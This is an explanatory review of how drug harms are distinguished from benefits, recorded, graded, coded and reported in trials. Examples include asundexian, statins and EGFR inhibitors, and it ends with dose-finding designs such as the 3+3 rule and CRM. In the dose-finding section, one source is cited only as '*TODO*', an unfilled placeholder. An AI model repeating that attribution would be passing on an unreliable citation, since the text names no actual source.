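Large trials of later drugs in the class confirmed that the blood-pressure effect was off-target. Dalcetrapib, evacetrapib and anacetrapib all blocked CETP but raised systolic pressure by at most about 1 mmHg. The evidence that the excess deaths in ILLUMINATE were also off-target is less direct, because they included deaths from cancer and infection, which higher blood pressure does not readily explain. But none of the three later drugs increased mortality.

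But removing the harm didn't produce a useful class of drugs. Patients in the dalcetrapib and evacetrapib trials didn't benefit. Anacetrapib did help. In the REVEAL trial of 30,449 people, 10.8% of those taking it had a major coronary event over about four years, compared with 11.8% of those on placebo. Merck decided not to seek approval for it.

### Statins and diabetes

Statins lower LDL by blocking HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme the liver needs to make cholesterol. They also slightly raise the risk of type 2 diabetes, and for some years nobody knew whether blocking the enzyme was the cause. Comparing drugs within the class, as had been done with torcetrapib, could not answer the question, because a harm common to all statins might come from blocking the enzyme or from affecting some other molecule.

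Swerdlow and colleagues (2015) studied people with inherited variants in the gene for the enzyme that statins block. These variants act like a very weak lifelong statin. The method, called Mendelian randomisation, relies on parents passing on variants more or less at random, so carriers and non-carriers should be alike in most other respects, like the arms of a trial. Each copy of one variant lowered LDL by about 0.07 mmol/L and raised the odds of diabetes by about 6%. Carriers also tended to be slightly heavier. In statin trials with 129,170 participants, the researchers also found that the drugs, or higher doses of them, raised the odds of diabetes by 12%.

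Carriers of the variant have a higher risk of diabetes even without taking a statin, so at least part of the harm must come through the intended target. A more selective statin would not avoid that part of the harm. The genetic result doesn't show which tissue is responsible, because an inherited variant affects the liver, muscle, fat and pancreas. If the diabetes arises outside the liver, a drug that stayed in the liver might still keep the benefit without causing it.

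Ference and colleagues (2016) found that variants in the gene for PCSK9, a different cholesterol target, also raised diabetes risk, by about the same amount for each unit of LDL lowering. That would suggest that the risk comes from low LDL itself or from the way cells take it up. Yet large trials of drugs that block PCSK9 have not shown more diabetes, although the trials were much shorter than a lifetime of carrying a variant.

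### EGFR inhibitors and rash

Many tumours grow in response to signals from the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR), which drugs such as cetuximab and erlotinib block. Skin cells need the same receptor to grow and repair themselves, so most patients who take these drugs develop an acne-like rash. This harm is on-target but occurs outside the tumour. Doctors noticed early on that patients with a rash tended to do better than those without one.

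In a trial of cetuximab for advanced bowel cancer, Jonker and colleagues (2007) reported a median survival of 2.6 months among treated patients without a rash, 4.8 months with a mild one and 8.4 months with a moderate or severe one. These figures don't establish that the rash is a reliable sign that the drug is working, because patients who die in the first few weeks have little time to develop one, so survival in the group without a rash looks worse whatever the drug does. Healthier patients may also react more strongly.

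The EVEREST trial tested the connection more directly. It randomly assigned 89 patients who had little or no rash after three weeks on cetuximab to the standard dose or to rising doses. The rising doses caused more skin reactions, and tumours shrank in 30% of patients on them, compared with 16% on the standard dose, but the patients did not live longer. So a higher dose can increase both effects, though the trial was too small to show much about survival.

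A drug's benefit and harm can occur separately even when both come from blocking the same receptor. When a bowel tumour has a mutation in KRAS, a protein further along the same signalling chain, it keeps growing even if cetuximab blocks the receptor. Karapetis and colleagues (2008) found that cetuximab did not improve survival in patients with these tumours, who can still get the rash. A genetic test of the tumour now identifies these patients so that they can avoid the treatment.

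The effects can be separated in some lung tumours because their EGFR is mutated, and osimertinib binds the mutated form more strongly than the normal receptor in the skin. In the FLAURA trial, 58% of patients on osimertinib had a rash or acne, compared with 78% of those on the older EGFR inhibitors erlotinib or gefitinib. Osimertinib also controlled the disease for longer, with a median of 18.9 months against 10.2.

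### Clotting and bleeding

When an injury breaks a blood vessel, a protein called tissue factor starts a chain of enzyme reactions in the blood. The chain ends with thrombin, which turns a dissolved protein into the fibrin threads that hold a clot together. The same enzymes build the clot that seals a cut and the clot that blocks an artery in the brain. Apixaban, a widely used anticoagulant, blocks factor Xa near the end of the chain, so it hinders both kinds of clot.

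This protection comes with a risk of bleeding, which Patel (2024), in *OCEANIC-AF*, puts at 2.7% to 3.5% a year for drugs like apixaban. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. Partly because of the bleeding risk, fewer than two-thirds of patients with this condition and a raised risk of stroke receive any oral anticoagulant.

Blocking factor XI seemed to offer a way to prevent harmful clots without causing bleeding, because factor XI mainly helps a clot grow after tissue factor has started it. *FXI and FXII in experimental stroke and FXI in clinical stroke trials* (Mencl, Langhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in baboons in which antibodies against factor XI let a clot form on an artificial vessel but kept it from growing enough to block the flow. The antibodies worked about as well as the anticoagulant heparin and did not prolong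 bleeding. People with low levels of factor XI also have fewer ischaemic strokes, the kind caused by a blocked artery, which gave the approach some support. But factor XI still plays some part in stopping bleeding. People born with very little of it can bleed after surgery, injury or childbirth, and their factor XI levels don't reliably predict how badly.

Bayer's asundexian is a tablet that blocks factor XIa, the active form of factor XI. In an early trial of 755 patients with atrial fibrillation, it blocked up to 94% of factor XIa activity and caused less bleeding than apixaban, but the trial was too small to compare stroke rates. Bayer then tested the same 50 mg daily dose in two large double-blind trials.

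| | OCEANIC-AF | OCEANIC-STROKE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14,810 with atrial fibrillation | 12,327 with a recent stroke or high-risk warning attack |
| Comparison | Apixaban | Placebo, with antiplatelet drugs in both arms |
| Median follow-up | 155 days | About 19 months |
| Main stroke outcome, asundexian against comparison | 1.3% against 0.4% | 6.2% against 8.4% |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | 3.79 (2.46 to 5.83) | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.84) |
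| Major bleeding, asundexian against comparison | 0.2% against 0.7% | 1.9% against 1.7% |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.32 (0.18 to 0.55) | 1.10 (0.85 to 1.44) |

The OCEANIC-AF trial had separate aims for efficacy and safety. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Asundexian Versus Apixaban in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (2024), asundexian had to be non-inferior to apixaban (not worse by more than a set margin) in preventing strokes and clots elsewhere in the body, and superior in avoiding major bleeding. Bayer stopped the trial early because 98 patients on asundexian had a stroke or such a clot, compared with 26 on apixaban. Major bleeding occurred in 17 patients on asundexian and 53 on apixaban. Patients on apixaban also did better on an outcome that combined the two kinds of event.

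Fewer bleeds and more strokes would also be expected from too small a dose of an ordinary anticoagulant, so the bleeding result does not prove that blocking factor XI is safer. *Personalized anticoagulant therapy in venous thromboembolism* concludes only that preserving the body's control of bleeding does not ensure enough protection from clots. Because every patient took either asundexian or apixaban, the trial cannot show whether asundexian prevented any strokes in atrial fibrillation.

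OCEANIC-STROKE is better evidence that the two effects can be separated. *Asundexian for Secondary Stroke Prevention* (Sharma, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which enrolled patients within 72 hours of a transient ischaemic attack (a brief warning episode) or an ischaemic stroke not caused by a clot from the heart. Adding asundexian to antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin reduced ischaemic strokes by about a quarter with no significant increase in major bleeding. In the earlier COMPASS trial, adding a low dose of rivaroxaban, which blocks factor Xa, to aspirin prevented cardiovascular events in patients with diseased arteries but also caused more major bleeding.

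The separation between benefit and harm may be incomplete. The confidence interval for major bleeding in OCEANIC-STROKE runs from 15% less to 44% more with asundexian than with placebo. Bayer reports that in the first 90 days the rate was 4.5 per 100 patient-years with asundexian and 3.1 with placebo, a difference of three or four major bleeds per 1,000 patients over that period. Among patients over 75, the rates were 2.6 and 1.7. An early excess is plausible because many patients take two antiplatelet drugs in the first weeks after a stroke, though differences between subgroups can arise by chance. Bleeding in the stomach and bowel was also more common with asundexian over the whole trial, but most of these bleeds were not major.

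The drug also has some effects apart from those on clotting. Bayer lists raised liver enzymes and, when patients take it with digoxin, a rise in the blood level of that heart drug, which has a very narrow therapeutic index.

The FDA approved asundexian on 9 November 2026 for use after stroke, according to Sharma's *Asundexian Shows Broad Stroke Prevention Benefits, Safety* (2026). The approval does not extend to atrial fibrillation, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves First Factor XIa Inhibitor for Secondary Stroke Prevention* (2026).

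### Why asundexian failed in atrial fibrillation

The explanation may be where the clots form. In atrial fibrillation, they usually start in a pouch of the heart where blood stagnates, and *Factor XI and XIa Inhibitors* suggests that tissue factor drives most of the clotting there, while factor XI plays only a minor part. Most patients in OCEANIC-STROKE had diseased arteries, but *The OCEANIC trial journey* (Caso, ten Cate and van Gelder, 2026) notes that only 33% of those in OCEANIC-AF did. If this explanation is right, the target is a poor one for atrial fibrillation, and a higher dose would not help.

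Caso and colleagues also consider that the dose may have been too low. In a small substudy of OCEANIC-AF, apixaban reduced thrombin production in blood samples more than asundexian did. The figure of 94% inhibition also needs some caution. *Inhibition of Factor XI Using RBD4059*, a paper on a competing drug, points out that Bayer used its own assay rather than the clot-based test common in other factor XI trials.

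The two trials also had different criteria for success. In the stroke trial, asundexian had to provide benefit beyond that of antiplatelet drugs, while in the atrial fibrillation trial it had to match one of the best anticoagulants available. A drug with a moderate effect could succeed in one trial and fail in the other even if it worked equally well in both diseases.

Other factor XI drugs may help settle the question. Abelacimab, a monthly injection, caused far less bleeding than rivaroxaban in a trial of 1,287 patients with atrial fibrillation. Strokes were slightly more common at both abelacimab doses, but the trial was too small to show whether the difference was real. Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson stopped one trial of milvexian, their twice-daily tablet, in patients with acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, because it was unlikely to show a benefit (Fierce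 Biotech, 2025, *Bayer's asundexian cuts stroke risk in phase 3*).

LIBREXIA-AF, a trial of milvexian in atrial fibrillation, tests the underdosing theory more directly. Its 20,284 participants take either apixaban or 100 mg of milvexian twice a day, four times the dose in the companies' stroke trial. Results are expected in 2027 (BioSpace, 2026, *Bayer wins first-in-class FDA nod for blood thinner*). The higher dose may cause more bleeding. In an earlier trial in stroke patients, major bleeding was somewhat more common at 50 mg twice a day and above, although those patients were also taking antiplatelet drugs.

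### Telling a shared cause from a coincidence

Investigators can define and count two endpoints separately even when one mechanism produces both, but the totals in a trial report do not show that connection. Suppose 40 of 100 patients in a trial respond to a cancer drug and 40 get a rash. The two groups could be the same 40 people, or they could have no one in common. Even a complete overlap would not prove that one mechanism caused both effects, because those patients might simply have more of the drug in their blood, which would increase on-target and off-target effects alike.

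Removing the target gives stronger evidence. If the drug still causes the harm in an animal that lacks the target protein, it must be acting through something else. If the harm disappears, the target is probably responsible, provided the animal is otherwise normal. In people, inherited variants can provide similar evidence, but their effects are usually small and last a lifetime, whereas a drug may block most of a protein for a few years. A variant that causes no detectable harm therefore doesn't show that strong inhibition is safe.

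Another way to test whether a harm comes from a drug's target is to compare chemically unrelated drugs that act on that target, since they are unlikely to share off-target effects. If they all cause the harm, that suggests the target is responsible, and if one of them doesn't, the harm may be avoidable. But a drug can also seem safer because it blocks the target less effectively, so to show that the harm can be separated from the benefit, investigators need to compare the drugs at doses that give patients the same benefit.

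## How adverse events are found, graded and coded

A comparison of two drugs' harms can be no more reliable than the adverse event counts it uses. Before a patient's nausea appears in a results table, someone has to learn of it, judge how severe it was, translate it into a standard term and decide whether the drug might have caused it, and each of these steps can change the total.

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman in a cancer trial feels queasy for four days after each dose of a new drug. She has recovered by her next clinic visit.

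### Asking about symptoms

Only the patient knows about her nausea, so whether anyone records it may depend on how the nurse asks. If the nurse asks "How have you been feeling?", the patient may answer "fine" because she feels fine today or because she thinks nausea is part of having cancer. If the nurse reads out a list of symptoms that includes nausea, the patient will probably report it.

Allen, Chandler and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials*, reviewed 33 studies, most of which compared open questions with checklists. Where they could calculate a ratio, the share of participants who reported at least one adverse event was 0.12 to 0.64 times as high with an open question as with a checklist. If 50% of a trial's participants would report an event on a checklist, only 6% to 32% of participants would report one in answer to an open question.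 The gap can be especially wide for embarrassing symptoms. Montejo-González and colleagues (1997) studied 344 patients on SSRI antidepressants and found that 14% mentioned sexual problems unprompted, but 58% reported them when the doctor asked directly.

Some researchers prefer the open question because it filters out trivial complaints. In six studies in the Cochrane review by Allen and colleagues, patients tended to mention the more severe or bothersome events first and added some of the lesser ones only when asked specifically, which gives this view some support. But in two others, patients mentioned quite severe or debilitating events only in an interview. *How experiences become data* describes malaria and HIV drug trials in which researchers questioned the same participants in three ways. A checklist produced more reports than a general enquiry, and a long interview produced still more.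 The trial staff attributed none of the extra events to the drugs, though staff judgements about single cases are weak evidence of cause.

Comparing the arms of a trial is fair as long as patients in both arms are asked the same question. Allen and colleagues could not tell whether one method is better at revealing a real difference between the arms, because the studies were too varied and too poor. Comparisons between trials are less reliable. If 8% of patients had nausea in one trial and 25% in another, the second drug might be worse, or the second trial might have picked up more nausea by using a checklist.

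Trials of antimalarial drugs differ in how they ask about symptoms. *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs* surveyed 39 interventional studies and found that 12 combined general and specific questions, 10 used only specific ones and 7 used only general ones. Some investigators asked parents whether the child had suffered a side effect "from the drug", which makes the parent decide the cause before reporting the symptom. An expert panel in *Working towards consensus on methods used to elicit participant-reported safety data* advised against this wording and preferred to ask about any change or new complaint since the last visit.

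### Diaries and laboratory tests

A daily diary would probably catch the patient's nausea, because she would write it down while she still had it. Vaccine trials routinely use diaries. In the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine (Polack et al., 2020), a subset of participants filled in an electronic diary for a week after each injection. Among placebo recipients aged 16 to 55 in that subset, 23% recorded fatigue after the second dose, but only 12% of all placebo recipients reported any adverse event through the trial's ordinary reporting. The comparison is rough because the two groups are not identical, but the vaccine cannot explain the difference, since both groups received a placebo. Diaries are more work for patients, and many would stop filling them in during a trial lasting years.

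Laboratory tests can detect harms that the patient cannot feel. Chemotherapy often reduces the number of neutrophils, the white blood cells that are the body's main defence against bacteria. The count is typically lowest a week or two after a dose and then recovers. If investigators test the blood only once every three weeks, just before each dose, they may record a normal count in a patient who was at risk of a dangerous infection ten days earlier. A trial arm with more frequent blood tests will therefore tend to record more abnormal results, even if the two treatments are equally toxic.

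### Severity and seriousness

Once the nurse knows of the nausea, a clinician grades it. Most cancer trials use the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025) or an earlier version. This is a catalogue of adverse events with a severity scale for each, and *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* puts its length at about 800 terms. The individual scales follow a general one:

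| Grade | General meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, with few or no symptoms and no need for treatment |
| 2 | Moderate; needs minor treatment, or limits tasks such as shopping and cooking |
| 3 | Severe but not immediately life-threatening; needs hospital care, or limits washing, dressing and eating |
| 4 | Life-threatening; needs urgent treatment |
| 5 | Death related to the event |

An event needs to meet only one of a grade's conditions. On the general scale, a patient's nausea is grade 2 if she can't cook and grade 3 if she needs to go into hospital. Many terms lack some of the grades. A low neutrophil count, for example, has no grade 5, because any death would be from the infection that follows.

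Severity is different from seriousness, which American regulations define by outcome. An adverse event is serious if it causes death, immediate danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if doctors have to intervene to prevent one of these. A headache that keeps someone in bed for a day may be severe, but it is not serious. A small heart attack with mild symptoms is serious because the patient goes into hospital. Protocols base dose reductions, and often the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity, on the severity grade. How quickly the sponsor must report an event depends on its seriousness. FDA normally allows 15 days for a serious and unexpected suspected adverse reaction, and seven if it is fatal or life-threatening.

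### A change in the scale

Before the National Cancer Institute first issued its criteria in the early 1980s, clinicians used their own terms and grades, which made trials hard to compare, according to the institute's *NCI Releases Updated Version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events*. But the common scale also changes. Version 6.0, released in July 2025, assigns nearly every neutrophil count a grade one lower than the institute's *CTCAE v5.0* (2017) did.

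| Neutrophils per cubic millimetre | Grade in v5.0 | Grade in v6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 up to the lower limit of normal | 1 | None |
| 1,000 to 1,500 | 2 | 1 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 to 500 | 4 | 3 |
| Under 100 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lowest neutrophil count is between 500 and 1,000 in 30 of 100 trial patients, between 100 and 500 in another 18, and below 100 in 2. With the same blood test results, the drug caused a low neutrophil count of grade 3 or worse in 50% of patients under version 5.0 and in 20% under version 6.0.

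The institute gave no reason for this change, but Merz (2025) suggests two in *A paradigm shift in neutrophil adverse event grading*. First, many people with African or Arabian ancestry carry a variant called Duffy null, which lowers the number of neutrophils in the blood without raising the risk of infection. Their lower limit of normal is about 1,200, compared with 2,000 for other adults, so under the old scale about a quarter of healthy carriers had a grade 1 or 2 adverse event before taking any drug. Second, newer cancer drugs affect neutrophils differently from older chemotherapy. About two-thirds of patients taking CDK4/6 inhibitors for breast cancer developed a low count of grade 3 or 4 on the old scale, but fewer than 2% developed febrile neutropenia, a low count with fever that often means a dangerous infection.

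Both reasons suggest that the new grades correspond better to danger. But the revision did not change the definition of febrile neutropenia, which is still a count below 1,000 with fever and is always at least grade 3. In a sequel, Merz (2025) points out that a patient with a count of 800 and a fever now has a moderate blood result but a severe complication, even though the complication is defined partly by that result. She recommends lowering the threshold for the complication to 500.

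Other scales changed too. A platelet count of 20,000 went from grade 4 to grade 3. A low lymphocyte count used to have four grades and now has only grade 1, so a count below 200 went from "life-threatening" to "mild". These changes make drugs look safer, but the change to the scale for the enzyme GGT can do the opposite. GGT rises in the blood when the liver is under strain. If a patient starts a trial with a high level and it rises to 1.8 times that value, the rise has no grade in version 5.0 but is grade 2 in version 6.0.

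Versions 5.0 and 6.0 will both be in use for years. The National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE v6.0 Implementation FAQs* (2025) states that the institute's own studies already using version 5.0 will continue with it until they end. The institute expects version 7.0 between 2027 and 2030. It has published a table for converting old grades into new ones, but for neutrophils the old grade alone is not enough. A patient with an old grade 4 might have had a count of 400, which is now grade 3, or 50, which is still grade 4. For trials that begin under one version and end under the other, Merz recommends reporting how many patients fell in each range of counts.

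### Clinicians' grades and patients' reports

Clinicians assign CTCAE grades even to symptoms that only the patient can feel. Ethan Basch and colleagues (2006) asked 400 cancer outpatients and their clinicians to grade the same 11 symptoms separately. Most pairs agreed or differed by a single grade, but when they differed, the patient usually gave the higher grade. Patients and clinicians agreed more often about vomiting and diarrhoea than about fatigue and breathlessness, which are harder for others to observe.

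Basch and colleagues (2009) then followed 163 people with lung cancer over repeated visits. The patients reported symptoms earlier and more often than their clinicians did, and their reports matched their everyday health more closely. But the clinicians' grades better predicted deaths and emergency visits. A clinician may discount fatigue that does not signal danger. This is sensible when deciding whether to stop treatment, but it misleads future patients about how they will feel.

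In a larger comparison, Di Maio and colleagues (2015) used data from 1,090 patients in three cancer trials. For six side effects, doctors failed to record 41% to 74% of the cases that patients reported on a questionnaire. Even when patients said they had a symptom "very much", doctors missed 13% to 50% of cases. Some disagreement in such studies arises because doctors and patients are asked about different symptoms. *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity in early-stage breast cancer*, for example, compares clinicians' grades for mucositis, an inflammation of the lining of the mouth, with patients' answers about having a dry mouth, although a patient can have one without the other.

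The National Cancer Institute therefore developed PRO-CTCAE (PRO stands for patient-reported outcome), a library of 124 questions about 78 symptoms that patients answer themselves. Depending on the symptom, they rate how often they had it in the past week, how severe it was at its worst or how much it interfered with their lives. The patient in the example would rate both the frequency and the severity of her nausea. Her ratings are not CTCAE grades, because nausea can be "very severe" without threatening her life, so trials report patients' ratings and clinicians' grades side by side.

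The PRO-CTCAE has 124 questions, too many to answer at every visit, so investigators choose a subset. In *Selecting a PRO-CTCAE-based subset for patient-reported symptom monitoring in prostate cancer patients*, patients and health workers chose 13 symptoms, including hot flushes, urinary urgency and sadness. A short list like this is good for measuring expected harms, but patients still need a blank space or an open question to report unexpected symptoms.

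### Coding and the MedDRA hierarchy

Patients may describe the same complaint as feeling queasy, feeling sick or having an upset stomach. To count these reports together, a coder working for the sponsor translates each phrase into a term from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which arranges its terms in five levels.

| Level | Approximate size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Over 80,000 | Feeling queasy |
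| Preferred term | Over 20,000 | Nausea |
| High level term | 1,700 | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| High level group term | 300 | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| System organ class | 27 | Gastrointestinal disorders |

MedDRA's lowest level terms are the different ways of describing a medical concept, and the preferred term names that concept. Results tables normally have one row for each preferred term, grouped by system organ class, the top level of the hierarchy. Every term in CTCAE version 6.0 is also a MedDRA lowest level term, and CTCAE groups its terms by system organ class.

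With so many preferred terms, doctors can easily describe one illness in several ways. In an invented trial with 1,000 people in each arm, a drug injures the liver in 30 people, compared with 10 on placebo. Each doctor records what seems most striking, and the coder gives each patient one term:

| Preferred term | System organ class | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine aminotransferase increased | Investigations | 10 | 4 |
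| Hepatic enzyme increased | Investigations | 7 | 2 |
| Jaundice | Hepatobiliary disorders | 5 | 1 |
| Hepatitis | Hepatobiliary disorders | 4 | 2 |
| Liver injury | Hepatobiliary disorders | 4 | 1 |

No row shows a statistically significant difference, but the total of 30 against 10 would arise by chance only about once in 700 trials of a harmless drug. Many journal articles list only events that affected at least a few per cent of patients. A 2% cut-off would remove all five rows from the published table, although 3% of patients on the drug had a liver injury.

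Sorting terms by organ class can still separate signs of the same condition. Some preferred terms belong to more than one class, but MedDRA places abnormal test results only under "Investigations", so a table sorted by organ never puts a raised liver enzyme next to jaundice. Analysts therefore use Standardised MedDRA Queries, which are ready-made lists of the terms that could point to one condition, such as a drug-related liver disorder. A broad query catches more real cases but also more false ones, because a liver enzyme can rise for many harmless reasons. Enough false cases in both arms can hide a real difference between them. Analysts need to choose the query before they see the results, for the same reason that investigators fix the primary endpoint in advance.

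Adding up the rows by hand instead of using a query can count the same patient more than once. In the example each patient has only one term, but a real patient with hepatitis may also have jaundice and a raised enzyme, and would count three times. CTCAE includes instructions to prevent some of this. For example, a clinician who reports aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, should not also report each of the low blood counts it causes.

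### Assigning a cause

The investigator usually also records how likely it is that the drug caused the event, often on a scale such as unrelated, unlikely, possible, probable and definite. For the patient's nausea, the investigator can consider whether it follows each dose, whether the drug is known to cause nausea, and whether the cancer or another medicine would explain it.

Experts often disagree about whether a drug caused an adverse event. Arimone and colleagues (2005) asked five drug safety specialists to judge 150 drug-event pairs. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

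Placebo arms provide a better test of investigators' judgements, because the drug cannot have caused the adverse events. Hillman and colleagues (2010) examined placebo-controlled cancer trials and found that investigators had attributed nearly half of the adverse events in placebo patients to the treatment. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, 5% of placebo recipients had an adverse event that investigators considered related to the injection. Some of those judgements may have been right, since an injection can make an arm sore even without the vaccine, whereas a dummy tablet has no comparable effect.

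Wrongly clearing a drug can be worse than wrongly blaming it. In 1993, the US National Institutes of Health gave fialuridine, an experimental treatment for hepatitis B, to 15 patients. Seven developed liver failure, and five of them died. Investigators had attributed deaths in earlier, shorter studies to the patients' existing illnesses. The error was easy to make because the drug damaged the same organ as the disease it was meant to treat. Investigators who judge cause by what they already know about a drug tend to recognise its familiar harms and miss new ones.

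For common events, comparing the arms makes most judgements about whether the drug caused a particular patient's event unnecessary. If 30% of patients on the drug have nausea and 12% of those on placebo do, the drug accounts for the nausea of about 18 in every 100 patients who take it, and there is no need to identify which 18. A table limited to "treatment-related" events relies on the investigators' opinions instead of this comparison.

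### The nocebo effect

Patients may feel unwell because they expect a treatment to harm them, which researchers call the nocebo effect. Rief and colleagues (2009) compared the placebo arms of antidepressant trials. About 19% of placebo patients reported a dry mouth in trials of tricyclics, an older group of drugs well known for this side effect, compared with about 6% in trials of SSRIs. Different methods of questioning may explain part of the gap, but patients who have been warned about a dry mouth are also more likely to notice one.

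An ordinary placebo arm can't show how large the nocebo effect is, because it also includes symptoms that people would have had anyway. The SAMSON trial (Wood and colleagues, 2020) added periods without any tablet. Its 60 participants had all given up statins because of side effects that began within two weeks. Each received twelve one-month bottles in random order, four containing atorvastatin, four containing placebo and four empty. They scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a smartphone every day.

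The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. Taking a statin therefore added 8.3 points, and taking a placebo added 7.4, about 90% as much. The participants did feel worse when they took the tablets, but they had been wrong about the reason. After seeing their own results, half of them went back on a statin.

The trial does not rule out that statins cause symptoms in some people. It was small, its average could hide one person's real reaction, and it chose people whose side effects had begun quickly, while some muscle damage takes longer. A pooled analysis by the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (2022) covered 123,940 people in 19 placebo-controlled trials. Muscle pain or weakness affected 27.1% of those on statins and 26.6% of those on placebo. Statins therefore do seem to cause a little muscle pain, but attributing the whole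 27.1% to them would overstate their effect more than fiftyfold.

### Reporting standards

Readers of a trial report need to know how the investigators took these steps. CONSORT is the main reporting standard for randomised trials. According to *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, its 2001 checklist had only one item on adverse events, and a separate extension on harms followed in 2004. CONSORT Harms 2022 replaced the extension by building harms into the main checklist. Authors must define their planned outcomes for harm as fully as those for benefit, state how and when they assessed them, and explain how they found and selected any harms they had not planned to study. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) updated the main standard, which now includes an item on whether investigators looked for harms systematically.

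Another guideline, ICH E19, allows sponsors to collect less safety data in late-stage trials of drugs whose safety is already well understood. The International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, completed the guideline in 2022. With a regulator's agreement, investigators may stop recording some non-serious adverse events and routine laboratory results. They must still record deaths, serious adverse events, events that make a patient stop treatment, and any harms of particular concern. Collecting less data makes a very large trial cheaper, and a large trial may reveal a serious harm that a smaller one would miss. However, the trial may miss unexpected minor harms that the omitted data would have shown.

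Published reports often leave out details that CONSORT requires. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* reviewed 184 reports from four leading medical journals and found that only 29% gave the prompts investigators used to ask about adverse events. In 84%, the analysis ignored repeated events, usually by counting patients with at least one, so a patient who felt sick after every dose would count the same as one who felt sick once. Although 80% of the reports stated how many people had withdrawn, only 35% of those stated whether adverse events were the reason.

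Reviewers have begun to score trials against CONSORT Harms 2022. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* assessed eight trials, which met between 21% and 64% of the recommendations, with a median of 50%. Three fully defined their benefit and harm outcomes in advance. The trials were published between 2011 and 2023, so most could not have followed the new checklist, but readers still lack the information they left out.

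An overall score can also hide where the gaps are, because the merged checklist includes items that have little to do with harm. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* gives item-by-item results for 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery. All 58 reports explained the scientific background, and 56 described the treatments in enough detail to repeat them. But only 14 fully defined their outcomes for benefit and harm, and only 11 stated objectives for both.

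## Dose-finding in cancer trials, from the maximum tolerated to the optimal dose

Adverse event counts also determine how much of a cancer drug patients will take. In a drug's first trial, investigators give small groups of patients rising doses, using the number of severe adverse events in one group to decide whether the next group gets more. For decades, researchers in most of these trials chose the dose based only on harm, not on whether tumours shrank, and measured the benefit later, at that dose.

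### Escalation on toxicity alone

A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is an adverse event that counts against raising the dose, and each protocol sets its own definition. According to Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, a DLT is often defined as an adverse event of CTCAE grade 3 or higher in the first treatment cycle, which usually lasts three or four weeks. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the highest dose whose DLT rate stays within a set limit, commonly between 20% and 33%.

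This approach made sense for chemotherapy, which damages dividing cells in both the tumour and the bone marrow. A larger dose kills more of both. If benefit always rises with dose, the best dose is the highest one that patients can bear, and investigators can find it without measuring benefit.

There were practical reasons too. A dangerous fall in blood counts shows up within weeks, but a tumour may take months to shrink. Patients in a first trial often have different cancers, so a combined response rate would mean little. *TODO*, a paper that proposes a newer trial design, adds that few cancer patients were available for trials and their need was urgent, so companies tended to take a high dose forward, believing it would work better.

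### The 3+3 rule

The traditional way to find the MTD is the 3+3 rule. Investigators treat three patients at a dose. If none has a DLT, they move up to the next dose, and if two or three do, they stop raising the dose. If exactly one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose and move up only if none of the new patients has a DLT. The MTD is the highest dose at which no more than one patient in six had a DLT.

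If p is the true DLT rate at a dose, the chance of moving past it is

P(escalate) = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a DLT. The second is the chance that exactly one of them does and none of the next three does.

| True DLT rate | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

About one trial in six would escalate beyond a dose that severely harms half of patients. At a dose with a true rate of severe harm of 30%, which is close to the target in many protocols, about half of trials would do so.

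The errors also build up over several doses. Suppose four hypothetical doses have true DLT rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and the investigators want the fourth. The chances of passing the first three are 97%, 91% and 71%, so 37% of trials would stop before anyone received the fourth dose. Even a trial that ends at the right dose measures its toxicity imprecisely. If one patient in six has a DLT, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to 64%.

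### The continual reassessment method and BOIN

The 3+3 rule looks only at patients on the current dose. In 1990, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method (CRM), which uses the results from every dose at once. The investigators first write down a guess of the DLT rate at each dose, and the method then assumes that the true rates are

p_j = s_j^exp(a)

where s_j is the guess for dose j and a is a single unknown number. When a is 0, the guesses are exactly right. A negative a makes every dose more toxic than expected and a positive a makes every dose less toxic. After each group of patients, a computer works out how well each value of a fits the results so far, using the product over all doses of

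p_j^y_j × (1 − p_j)^(n_j − y_j)

where n_j is the number of patients treated at dose j and y_j is the number who had a DLT. It combines this with the investigators' initial uncertainty about a, and the next patients get the dose whose estimated DLT rate is closest to the target.

In an invented trial with a target of 30%, the initial guesses for the four doses are 5%, 12%, 25% and 40%. Three patients receive each of the first three doses. None has a DLT at the first or second dose, but two do at the third. The value of exp(a) that best fits all nine results is about 0.83, which raises the four estimates to 8%, 17%, 32% and 47%. The third dose is still the closest to 30%, so the next patients would receive it. The 3+3 rule would have ruled that dose out after two DLTs in three patients.

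Doctors may hesitate to treat more patients at a dose that has just harmed two out of three, and many CRM trials add a rule against doses that are probably too toxic. The result also depends on the shape of the curve the investigators assumed at the start.

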